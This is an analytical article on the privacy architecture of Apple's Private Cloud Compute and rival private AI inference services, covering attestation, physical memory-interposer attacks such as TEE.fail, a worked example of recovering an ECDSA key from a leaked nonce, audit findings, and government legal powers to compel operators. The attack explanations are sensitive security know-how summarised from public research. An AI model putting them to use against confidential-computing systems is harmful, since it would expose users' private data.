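With the expansion to Google Cloud, Apple no longer designs the chips that process the most demanding requests, though it still approves the software. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's side of the system. NVIDIA confirmed that its Blackwell GPUs run some of the new Apple models on Google Cloud.

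| Company | Technology | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) | Isolates a confidential virtual machine from the host computer and attests to its software |
| NVIDIA | Confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs | Protects data while the GPU runs the model |
| Google | Titan security chip | Helps ensure the integrity of the start-up process and the hardware platform |

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes these as three stacked layers of trust, with Titan as the anchor. But Intel's attestation has its own root of trust and can be signed without Google's chip. According to Intel's guide to TDX, the processor produces a report containing the virtual machine's measurements at the machine's request. A separate protected program on the same host verifies that the report came from that host, then signs it with a private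 key whose authority comes from Intel.

Confidential computing normally aims to protect data without requiring customers to trust the host computer's software. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains that this software includes the start-up firmware, the host's operating system and the hypervisor (the program that manages virtual machines). Ideally, a cloud company could run any host software without being able to read the protected data.

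Apple did not want to depend on that separation. It explained in June 2026 that it treats everything from the firmware to the applications, including the host's operating system, as part of the trusted system. All of it has to meet the requirements for transparency and no privileged access. Otherwise, someone who controls the host might learn secrets through a side channel, indirect evidence such as timing or patterns of memory use. Apple and Google built an open-source set of host programs for PCC so that outsiders can inspect this layer too.

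Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. If someone replaced a server on its way to the data centre, the replacement should be missing from the ledger. The ledger cannot rule out tampering with a listed machine. Apple does not specify in its announcement whether users' devices consult the ledger or whether outsiders can read it.

Components that can leak user data now need roots of trust from two independent vendors, which is the most important change for the commenter's objection. If such a component needs valid statements from both Intel and Google, for example, Apple could not create a false node alone, because it has neither company's signing keys.

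This does not help with the original nodes, which are still in service and depend on Apple's certificate. A device that accepts both kinds of node could still be given a fake Apple node, unless it requires Google's hardware for certain requests. Apple also writes the device software that enforces the two-vendor rule, so it could remove the rule in an update, although researchers could examine that update.

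### Which protections were in place

Apple did not say in what order the Google Cloud nodes would gain their protections during the summer preview, so a user who tried the new features in July could not know whether, for example, the two-vendor rule was already in force.

On 24 June Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reported on a keynote at the Confidential Computing Summit by Ivan Krstić, who leads security engineering at Apple. Krstić described an environment with attestation for both the host and the virtual machines on it. He also presented four levels of security for cloud AI:

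- Level 0 relies largely on company policies.
- Level 1 adds sealed environments that outsiders can audit, with measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs.
- Level 2 adds verifiable transparency, anonymous authentication and non-targetability.
- Level 3 adds defences against advanced side-channel attacks and tampering in the hardware supply chain, and reduces trust in the cloud company.

Apple designed this scale and places PCC at the top, so the ranking is not independent evidence. It does show that Apple considers confidential computing insufficient by itself. Google cannot approve PCC software, but it makes one of the security chips and has physical possession of the servers, so Converge Digest overstates the case when it concludes that the expansion does not transfer trust to Google Cloud.

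Apple promised to cover the Google Cloud system in an update to its security guide later in 2026. The contents list that ConductAtlas recorded in July has chapters on hardware integrity and the hardware root of trust, but none named after Google Cloud. The list describes the root of trust as "custom-built server hardware", which fits Apple's own nodes better than Google's. Apple does not seem to have announced since then that the full set of protections is active. EY's reports cannot show whether they are, because they describe only Apple silicon and the later one covers a period that ended before the expansion.

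### More companies to deceive and more to trust

Adding vendors makes a false attestation harder, but it also creates more places where data can leak. A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose there is a 1% chance in a given year that an attacker can forge Intel's attestations, the same chance for Google's, and no connection between the two. If a device requires both, the chance that the attacker can forge a complete attestation is

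0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

With one vendor it would be 1%, so the second root makes forgery a hundred times less likely.

Now consider leaks. The request is readable inside both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU while the model runs. If each has a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes data, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or about 2%

With one chip, the figure would again be 1%. A second root of trust does not help with this kind of flaw, because both vendors can truthfully attest to a machine that leaks.

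The real probabilities are unknown, but flaws in this kind of hardware are common. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists TDXdown and Heckler, two attacks from 2024 that affected TDX. It also records that in February 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip. An attacker could have used it to load malicious microcode. PCC on Google Cloud doesn't use AMD processors, but the case shows how a mistake in firmware can undermine everything that runs above it.

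flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* is much more critical of the expansion. It objects that Apple repeated its old privacy promise although its Secure Enclave is no longer part of the system, and that there are no reproducible builds, which was already true of Apple's own nodes. Losing the Secure Enclave has a benefit that the criticism leaves out, because that chip is where Apple's exclusive control over the root of trust came from. For a user who mainly fears Apple, the new arrangement is stronger on paper. For a user who mainly fears hardware flaws, it is probably weaker.

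### Cheap attacks on server memory

The calculation above also assumes that the vendors' roots fail independently. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 weaken that assumption. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5 and therefore affects current confidential virtual machines, including those that use TDX.

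Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix developed TEE.fail. Their equipment cost under $1,000, according to CyberInsider, partly because they bought second-hand components. The attacker needs physical access to the server to fit the interposer into a memory slot. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attacker must also compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system, and that the attack then takes about three minutes.

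The attack works because Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, SC Media reports. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the data, so a program that writes the same data to the same address twice sends the same ciphertext over the wires both times.

Suppose a program writes the secret digits 1, 0, 0, 1 one after another to the same address. The interposer records four ciphertexts in the pattern X, Y, Y, X. The attacker cannot decrypt them, but if they can get the program to write a known 1 to that address and see X, they can work out the whole secret.

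Such patterns can expose the key that signs attestations. Intel's attestations use a signature method called ECDSA, which needs a new secret number u for every signature. The signature contains two numbers, r and s, and the processor calculates s as

s = (h + r · d) / u mod n

Here h is the hash of the signed statement, d is the permanent private key, and n is a fixed public number. Division works within the same remainder arithmetic as the rest of the formula. An attacker who learns u from the memory traffic can rearrange it:

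d = (s · u − h) / r mod n

With small numbers, let n = 11, h = 4, r = 5, d = 7 and u = 3. Then s = (4 + 35) / 3 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. An attacker who learns u for this one signature calculates 2 · 3 − 4 = 2, then looks for the number that, multiplied by 5, also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. That number is 7, the private key.

With the private key, an attacker can sign statements that software ran when it did not. This gives outsiders much the same power that the commenter feared Apple had. The researchers took keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so ordinary security updates would not have prevented the theft.

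The attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without any TEE protection while appearing to use NVIDIA's confidential computing. The researchers explain that NVIDIA's system uses the confidential virtual machine on the processor as its trust anchor. One physical attack on an Intel server can therefore defeat both companies' attestations, so Intel and NVIDIA would be a poor choice for a pair of independent roots of trust, even though they are separate companies.

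Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but according to SC Media neither plans to issue mitigations. Both companies treat such physical attacks as outside what their memory encryption is meant to withstand, so whoever runs the data centre has to protect the building.

### What the memory attacks mean for PCC

Nobody has reported using these attacks against PCC. They would not transfer directly to Apple's own nodes, because Apple puts the memory in the same package as the processor, leaving no slot for an interposer. But researchers cannot buy a PCC server to experiment on, so the lack of published hardware attacks is only weak evidence that Apple's nodes resist them.

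On Google Cloud, Apple's additions would obstruct an attacker who bought an Intel server, extracted its key at home and tried to pass the server off as a PCC node. The server would not be in the hardware ledger, and the attacker would have no valid statement from a Titan chip. Both obstacles work only if something checks the ledger and the second root before a device sends its request.

A person inside the data centre could attack a server that is already in the ledger. Its Titan chip could correctly report the approved software, because the interposer doesn't change that software. The attacker would still have to compromise the host's kernel. Apple made this harder by including the host in the trusted system. An administrator can't simply log in or start a modified kernel, so the attacker would need a flaw in the approved one.

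Google presumably certifies its own Titan chips, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary intruder. If it also extracted the Intel keys from servers in its own buildings, it could in principle produce both statements without Intel's help. The two-vendor rule prevents one company from forging everything only as long as that company cannot physically attack the other's hardware. In its announcement, Apple does not explain who guards the PCC servers inside Google's data centres or whether anyone from outside Google inspects them.

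## How other private inference services compare

Google and Meta run AI services with nearly the same privacy promise as PCC. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features that need a larger model than a phone can run. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have AI summarise their messages, which WhatsApp's ordinary servers cannot read. *OpenPcc*, a June 2026 paper, describes an open-source prototype designed to provide similar protection on hardware that anyone can buy.

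The table compares what an outsider can check about each system.

| | Apple PCC | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing | OpenPcc prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the root of trust | Apple for its own nodes, at least two independent vendors for the parts on Google Cloud that could leak data | Google for the chips that run the model, AMD for the servers around them | AMD and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
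| Are the binaries public? | Yes, up to 90 days after logging for Apple's own nodes | No, only their hashes | Eligible researchers can get them | The source code is public |
| Are the builds reproducible? | No | No | No | Not yet |
| Is the user anonymous to the server? | Yes, through outside relays and anonymous tokens | Yes, by similar means | Yes, by similar means | No, the relay is missing |
| What can the operator still change? | Software releases, some settings, certificates for its own nodes | Which software its internal systems approve | Software releases, secret models and instructions, the list of approved processors | Probably most software above the firmware |

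### Google checks its own servers

According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), no one but the user can access the data, not even Google. Administrators have no shell access to the servers, even in an emergency. The model runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and the surrounding servers use confidential virtual machines on AMD processors.

An Apple device looks up a node's measurement in the log itself. In Google's system, other Google services do the decisive checking. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe the process:

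1. The phone encrypts its data for a public key that is built into its software.
2. A Google service called Keystore holds the private key. It decrypts only for a server with a valid authorisation token.
3. Borg Prime, which coordinates all tasks on Google's network, issues that token after verifying the server's attestation.

Google could therefore expose user data by having Borg Prime approve a modified server that sends out copies of the data. Anderson and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group conclude that this could happen only if Google decided to do it "as a whole organization", so a single dishonest administrator could not do it alone.

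They consider Google's power unavoidable because anyone who designs a chip that computes on readable data could build in a hidden way to extract that data. This is true of the TPUs, but it doesn't explain why outsiders cannot inspect the software. Apple also designs its own chips, but it publishes its binaries.

Google publishes a hash of each application binary before the binary handles requests. An outsider can see that the software has changed, but not how. Anderson and colleagues found that, in effect, only Google and auditors it admits to its internal systems could check whether a component had been compromised. They also could not tell whether the log covered every configuration file that affects security. Google promised that later releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the binaries. In June 2026 *OpenPcc* still listed the service as publishing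 neither binaries nor source code, although some components, such as the library that encrypts the phone's connection, are open source.

### What NCC Group reviewed at Google

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the project in 2025. They spent 21 of those on the overall architecture, 20 on encryption and attestation, 44 on selected components and 15 on the public report. The AMD-based platform and the phone apps were out of scope.

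Reviewers of Google's service reported eleven findings: three of medium risk, four of low risk and four for information only. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory, which threatens the service but not privacy. The third was that Google can use timing to infer who sent a request if only one person authenticates during a given period and one request follows. Someone who regularly uploads very large documents could also stand out. Google replied that the service has enough users to hide such patterns.

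The reviewers sometimes had to rely on what Google showed them. To show that a crash would not save user data, Google deliberately crashed three programs during a screen-sharing session. None of them saved its memory, but their error messages still reached Google's crash tool. Google said it automatically removes everything except fixed text from such messages.

The reviewers also briefly examined more than 370 other Google services that the protected programs are allowed to contact. They found few obvious privacy problems, but a malicious program could ignore the limits on which services it may contact.

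### Meta relies on other companies' hardware

WhatsApp checks attestations against an AMD root key built into the app, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025). Meta therefore cannot pass off a fake server as genuine by certifying its own key, which Apple could do with its original nodes. Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software, and Fastly supplies the keys for the anonymous connection.

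Meta hired Trail of Bits to test WhatsApp Private Processing before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025 and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta fixed 16 issues, partly fixed four and left eight open.

One serious flaw was that attestations had no proof of freshness, so an attacker who extracted a server's private key once could keep presenting the same attestation and reading the requests that came in. WhatsApp also accepted any genuine AMD processor, wherever it was. A dishonest Meta engineer could have bought one, run Meta's real software on it, extracted the key with a physical attack, and put an ordinary computer with that key into Meta's network.

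WhatsApp now sends a new random number with each connection, and the processor must sign an attestation that includes it. An old attestation contains the wrong number, so the app rejects it. Meta also publishes the identities of its approved processors in a log. Outsiders still cannot verify that a listed processor is in Meta's data centre or that nobody has tampered with it, so Hess and colleagues consider that problem only partly fixed.

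Another finding resembles the darwin-init flaw in PCC. Meta's servers loaded certain settings after the hardware had measured the software, and an insider could have used those settings to load malicious code without changing the measurement. Meta now permits only a fixed set of these settings and checks their values.

### How Meta could have recognised its users

The unique-key attack on relays described earlier was possible because WhatsApp fetched its relay encryption key daily from a Meta server that could identify the logged-in user. The app now gets the key from Fastly and checks Meta's signature on it, so Meta would need Fastly's help to single someone out.

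The tokens that authorise requests had a subtler weakness. Meta has a secret key a and publishes A = a · G, where G is a fixed public value. The phone converts a random token into a value h, picks a random number r and sends

b = h + r · G

The server returns c = a · b. The phone removes the disguise:

t = c − r · A = a · h

When the phone later uses the token, it sends a hash that depends on t. The server can calculate a · h itself and check that the hash matches.

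The real system uses points on an elliptic curve, but the same steps work with remainders after division by 11. With G = 1, a = 3, h = 4 and r = 5, the public value A is 3 and the phone sends h + r · G = 9. The server returns 3 · 9 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 5. The phone subtracts r · A = 15 to get −10, which is equivalent to 1. This matches a · h = 12, which also leaves 1.

A dishonest server could return 8 instead of 5 to one chosen user. That user's phone doesn't know a, so it couldn't detect the error and would calculate 8 − 15 = −7, equivalent to 4. The token would later fail the check, and Meta could identify whose request it was from the failure. Meta now has to send a proof that it used the key belonging to A, and the app rejects tokens without a valid proof.

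### What outsiders still cannot check at Meta

Hess and colleagues rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem. In their example, an engineer changes the program that starts the server so that it compares only the first 4 of a hash's 32 bytes. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to find malicious software with a matching hash. The altered program would behave normally in tests, and its measurement would be in the public log.

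Meta responded with automated builds and records of where each component came from. These make it harder for one engineer to slip in a change, but the builds are still not fully reproducible. Trail of Bits wrote in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the firm's own list includes two high-severity problems, with reproducible builds and processor identity, that Meta had only partly fixed.

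Meta releases binaries to eligible researchers but keeps the model and its instructions secret, logging only their hashes. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Meta's service, reported 21 findings, and concluded that the service would be fully verifiable only if every file were open source and covered by attestation.

The log is also simpler than the Merkle tree described earlier. Cloudflare signs entries in an ordinary list, so users depend on Cloudflare to maintain that list honestly. Meta argues that an attacker would still need two companies to cooperate.

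Meta's published design is clearer than Apple's in two respects. Its software approvals expire, typically after a few weeks for the virtual machine's base software, and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours. Meta also has the phone resend the conversation with every message, whereas Apple's guide does not specify what PCC keeps between messages.

### OpenPcc and its seven properties

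*OpenPcc* compares six existing designs on seven properties. It gives Apple's 2024 PCC design full marks for end-to-end encryption, data non-retention, user anonymity and remote attestation, a half mark for reproducible builds, and no marks for separation of trust or non-proprietary hardware. Separation of trust means that the company running the service does not also vouch for the hardware, and non-proprietary hardware is hardware that anyone can buy.

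The paper is inconsistent about Google. Its text groups Google with Apple as companies that both run the service and control the hardware root of trust, but its table gives Google the highest rating for separating those roles. The AMD processors in Google's outer servers may explain the rating. The text is more accurate about the most important part of the system, because the model processes users' data on Google's own TPUs. The table also gives Anthropic no credit for remote attestation, although the text lists Anthropic among the companies whose designs provide it. The comparison omits Meta's service.

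The prototype runs Llama-3 8B in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX and one NVIDIA H100. An Intel service checks the evidence from both chips and signs a single statement, which also covers the server's encryption key.

Obtaining the statement takes about two seconds, but many requests can share it. If N requests use the same statement, the cost per request in milliseconds is

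2,032 / N + 1.53

Spread over 100 requests, that is about 22 milliseconds each. Compared with the same set-up without hardware protection, the whole system had a median increase of 6.73% in the delay before the first token and a median loss of 3.78% in generation speed. The delay grew most, by 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt. These figures come from a small model on one GPU, with all the machines in the test on the same host, so they provide little evidence about a large model spread over many GPUs.

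The prototype falls short of the full marks it receives in the paper's table. The paper acknowledges that the prototype has no relay to hide users' addresses, no reproducible system image and no finished transparency log. Its description of the user's checks mentions only one measurement of the virtual machine, that of the firmware, so a changed program above the firmware might go unnoticed. The user's software also accepts Intel processors whose security updates are out of date. Hess and colleagues rated a related mistake at Meta, a failure to verify the processor's reported update level, as a high-severity flaw.

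OpenPCC, with capital letters, is a different project, which Confident Security published in November 2025 as a standard for private AI services. In *Introducing OpenPCC*, the company's founder, Mortensen (2025), explains that the standard should hide prompts and answers from everyone involved in running the service. It also aims to prevent users from being identified through timing, payments and other metadata. The company released an open-source implementation written in Go, but its announcement contains no measurements or outside review.

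### OpenAI's planned exception for serious cases

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not appear to have launched a comparable service for ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. Anthropic has published a high-level design, and OpenAI has announced a plan.

In late 2025, while fighting a court order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI said it planned to add "client-side encryption" that would make conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI. Because a model needs readable text, the plan presumably also involves a protected server like PCC's. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and a small team of people could see the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or cybersecurity threats.

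Existing services can act against abuse without showing a prompt to an employee. Google filters answers inside its protected system. Meta also uses models to classify requests, and designed the traffic between its servers so that even the size of a message does not reveal the result of the classification to Meta. Apple can block a device's long-lived token.

OpenAI's exception would change the promise from "nobody can read this" to "nobody can read this unless our software flags it". How much privacy remains depends on how often the software is wrong. If 1,000 of a billion daily conversations were dangerous, and the software found all of those but wrongly flagged just 0.01% of the rest, reviewers would receive about 100,000 harmless conversations a day, or 100 for every dangerous one. A small team could not read that many, so OpenAI would need a filter that flags fewer, but it could later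 decide to enlarge the team.

Remote attestation could prove which filter a server runs and that text can leave only through this channel. Users still could not learn from the attestation what the filter flags if OpenAI kept the model or its instructions secret. A category such as "cybersecurity threats" could also cover a security researcher's ordinary work.

The exception also conflicts with anonymity. To help someone whose life is in danger, OpenAI would have to know who they are or who is threatening them, so the channel might need to reveal the user's identity along with the text. The exception could undo non-targetability too, because a filter secretly instructed to flag a certain name would collect conversations containing that name from every server, without the attacker having to steer any requests.

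OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing the filter and its instructions in a transparency log. The protected servers could also publish a signed count of the conversations they release. The count would reveal a sudden rise in releases but not a few extra ones aimed at one person.

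## What governments can order an operator to do

PCC's design protects users against people who steal keys, intruders who tamper with machines and employees who abuse their access. But a government can order Apple itself to act, and Apple writes and signs the software, runs the transparency log and certifies its own nodes.

Suppose investigators want to read what Clara asks an AI assistant. Three kinds of legal demand could help them:

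- A disclosure order demands data the operator already holds, such as Clara's old conversations.
- An interception order requires the operator to collect her future conversations with means it already has.
- A capability order requires the operator to build, sign or keep a means of access, such as server software that copies her requests.

One law can support more than one kind of order, because lawmakers did not write statutes around these categories. Any of these orders may come with a secrecy duty that forbids the operator from telling Clara or, in some cases, anyone.

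### Stored conversations and the OpenAI case

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information in a party's "possession, custody, or control". Rule 26 limits such demands to information that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case.

Authors and newspapers, including the *New York Times*, are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in 16 combined lawsuits (National Law Review, 2026). They asked for a large sample of ChatGPT conversations to see how the service produces text that they say copies their work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations were randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, and that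 the order did not affect business or API customers.

OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs and produce only those. Wang rejected the proposal, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Stein found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order restricts how the plaintiffs may use the conversations. These safeguards make it harder to identify users, but the content of a conversation can still reveal who wrote it.

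OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample was roughly 0.1% of them or less. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected texts, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

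A disclosure order can only cover data that exists, but a court can also order a company to stop deleting data. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have erased, including conversations users had deleted. That duty ended in September 2025. For a service like PCC, which is built to delete everything, such an order would be a more serious problem than a demand for old logs.

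OpenAI could fight these orders in public. In criminal investigations, the Stored Communications Act lets US authorities obtain the content of stored messages with a warrant. A court can also forbid the provider to tell the user about the warrant if the court has reason to believe that doing so would, for example, endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence.

### Future conversations

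Under the US Wiretap Act, a judge who authorises an interception can order a provider to give the technical help needed to carry it out unobtrusively and "with a minimum of interference" with the service.

In 2003 a federal appeals court in California applied that limit to an in-car assistance service. The FBI wanted to listen to conversations inside a car through the system's microphone. The company could turn the microphone on remotely with a function it used to recover stolen cars, but the driver could not use the system to call for help while the FBI was listening. The court accepted that the law required such companies to assist, but ruled against the order because disabling the service completely was more than a minimum of interference. The decision did not rest on the driver's privacy, so the court might have allowed an interception that left the service working.

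The main American power for foreign intelligence is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a warrant for each person. A special court reviews the general procedures every year, and the government then sends directives to providers. A provider must supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition" and protect the secrecy of the acquisition.

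A provider can challenge a directive before the same court. Yahoo challenged one in 2007 under the law that preceded section 702. The government asked for fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost its appeal in 2008. Yahoo's name stayed secret for about five more years.

In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider, after the surveillance courts had ruled that an unnamed company fell outside the old one. The definition now includes any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Congress exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. Critics such as Senator Ron Wyden objected that the wording could still cover a vast number of businesses that merely have access to someone else's equipment.

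The old definition already covered companies that store or process data for the public, which describes an AI service fairly well. The new wording probably matters more for companies that support such a service, such as one that owns the building or maintains the network. No public ruling has settled whether "assistance" can include rewriting the software that blocks the provider's own access.

The 2024 law set section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026 unless Congress extended it. Under the statute's transitional rules, directives in force when the power expires continue to bind providers until the directives' own end dates. The court's yearly approval of the procedures can last up to 12 months, so if the court approved them in March 2026, directives based on them could bind providers until March 2027 even without an extension.

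### Whether a US court can make Apple sign altered software

The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, allows federal courts to issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" and consistent with established legal principles. The Act doesn't mention software. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Courts have since considered how closely a company is connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it and whether the government needs its help.

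On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym in California applied the Act to an iPhone that had belonged to the employer of one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI had a warrant and the employer's consent, but not the passcode. Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI guess it by providing software that would:

1. stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong guesses
2. let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand
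3. remove the delays between guesses

The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone runs only operating-system software that Apple has signed. The order required Apple to make the software work only on that phone and let the company keep the phone on its premises during the work. Apple replied that it would have to create a new tool, which would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and that other investigators would soon demand the same. The government dropped the case on 28 March, after an outside party had unlocked the phone.

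Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in New York had reached the opposite conclusion on 29 February, in a drug case. The phone ran an older system, and Apple could extract some of its data without writing new software, as it had done for investigators many times before. Orenstein still refused to issue the order. He reasoned that Congress had considered what help companies must give and had not imposed this duty, so a court could not create it through a general law. He also found that Apple was too remote from the crime and that the burden was unreasonable. The government appealed but withdrew when someone gave it the passcode.

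The two decisions do not bind other judges, and no higher court has resolved the disagreement. A demand that Apple sign a PCC release for investigators would raise the same question, but a server release can affect many people at once.

### Technical capability notices in the United Kingdom

British law explicitly provides for capability orders. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. She must consider it necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance decisions, must approve it. The notice ensures that the company will be able to help when a warrant or other authorisation arrives, but it does not itself authorise anyone to read data.

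A notice can require the operator to remove "electronic protection" that it, or someone acting on its behalf, has applied. It can also include duties relating to the security of the service. Regulations under the Act add a duty to be able to hand over content in an intelligible form where reasonably practicable. The Home Secretary may give a notice to a company abroad and require it to act abroad.

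Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Home Secretary to consult the company before giving a notice and to take into account the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and the technical feasibility. None of these factors automatically prevents her from giving the notice. A notice lapses after two years unless she renews it or adds further requirements.

The same section forbids the company and its staff from revealing the notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission. The company must also comply with the notice, and the government can ask a civil court to enforce both duties. If the company is outside the UK, the government can do this only if the notice relates to interception or to communications data, such as who contacted whom and when.

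A notice also affects what a later warrant can demand. Under a warrant for interfering with equipment, an operator must take only steps that are reasonably practicable, according to the copy of the Act held by GUARDINT, a database on intelligence oversight. But if the operator has received a capability notice, the Act requires any steps that would have been reasonably practicable had it complied with the notice. The operator therefore cannot ignore the notice and then claim that it lacks the means to carry out the warrant.

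The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 extended the system. A company that asks the Home Secretary to review a notice does not have to comply with the disputed parts during the review, but it must not change the service in a way that would reduce its ability to assist. The Act also created a separate notice that requires a company to tell the government about certain changes before making them, so officials could learn of a new privacy feature before users do.

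Two further amendments could matter for services that run on rented machines. One allows a notice to one operator to secure the capability of another. The other extends the definition of an operator to companies abroad whose systems someone else uses to serve people in the UK. Together, they might allow the Home Secretary to give Google a notice about a service that Apple runs in Google's data centres. No court appears to have tested that reading.

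### Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection

Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. It keeps the encryption keys on the user's devices, so Apple cannot decrypt the stored data even with a valid warrant.

On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice in January. Singh and Johnson (2025), the judges who heard Apple's first challenge, summarise the article in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The article described a demand for a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, and said the demand had no known precedent in a major democracy.

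Later that month Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in the UK. Existing users would get some time to turn it off themselves, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026), citing Apple's support page, reports that ten categories of data, including device backups, photos and notes, now have only standard protection, for which Apple holds the keys. Another fifteen remain end-to-end encrypted, and the change does not affect iMessage or FaceTime.

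Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judges that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing ADP. This seems right for British users, because Apple can now decrypt data that it could not have decrypted under ADP. Apple did not have to write a secret access tool, and users could see that the protection was gone.

The withdrawal would not have satisfied a demand for data from other countries. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that a court filing in August 2025 described access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world. Computer Weekly also reported that the notice covered all iCloud data, not just data under ADP. The filing is weaker evidence than the notice itself would be, because it rested on "assumed facts" that the tribunal had told the two sides to agree on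 so that it could hear legal arguments in public.

On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the UK had issued a new order in September. Privacy International says the second order targeted British users and that the government had reportedly withdrawn the first. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's original claim because circumstances had changed. Apple filed another claim in July 2026.

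### Secrecy before the tribunal

Apple brought its claims to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Secretary asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the hearing secret. The judges, Singh and Johnson, called this "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. In April 2025 they also allowed publication of the parties' names and the subject of the case.

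The government still would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed. On 5 February 2026, the UK's information regulator decided that the Home Office was entitled to give that answer under freedom of information law (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed the notice, in a judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). The Home Secretary had argued that confirmation would damage national security. If that had been true, the tribunal's rules would have absolutely prohibited it. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that the tribunal had previously considered itself bound to accept the Home Secretary's assessment unless it was irrational or legally flawed.

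The judges found that the government had departed from its own policy in two ways, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026). It had let Apple brief members of the US administration and, the judges inferred, had authorised briefings to the press. The Home Office replied that it had investigated the newspaper reports and identified no government source, but it gave no details. It also offered no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm. The judges concluded that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice.

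This reasoning does little to help a company whose notice has not leaked. The secrecy duty failed here because newspapers, American politicians and apparently British officials had already revealed the central fact. Even then, according to a letter from two US legislators quoted in the judgment, Apple had permission to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but not Congress.

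As of early December 2026, the contents of the notice remain secret and nobody has ruled on whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public: whether the power covers interception outside the UK, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The decision on the second could affect any service that promises to prevent its operator from accessing user data.

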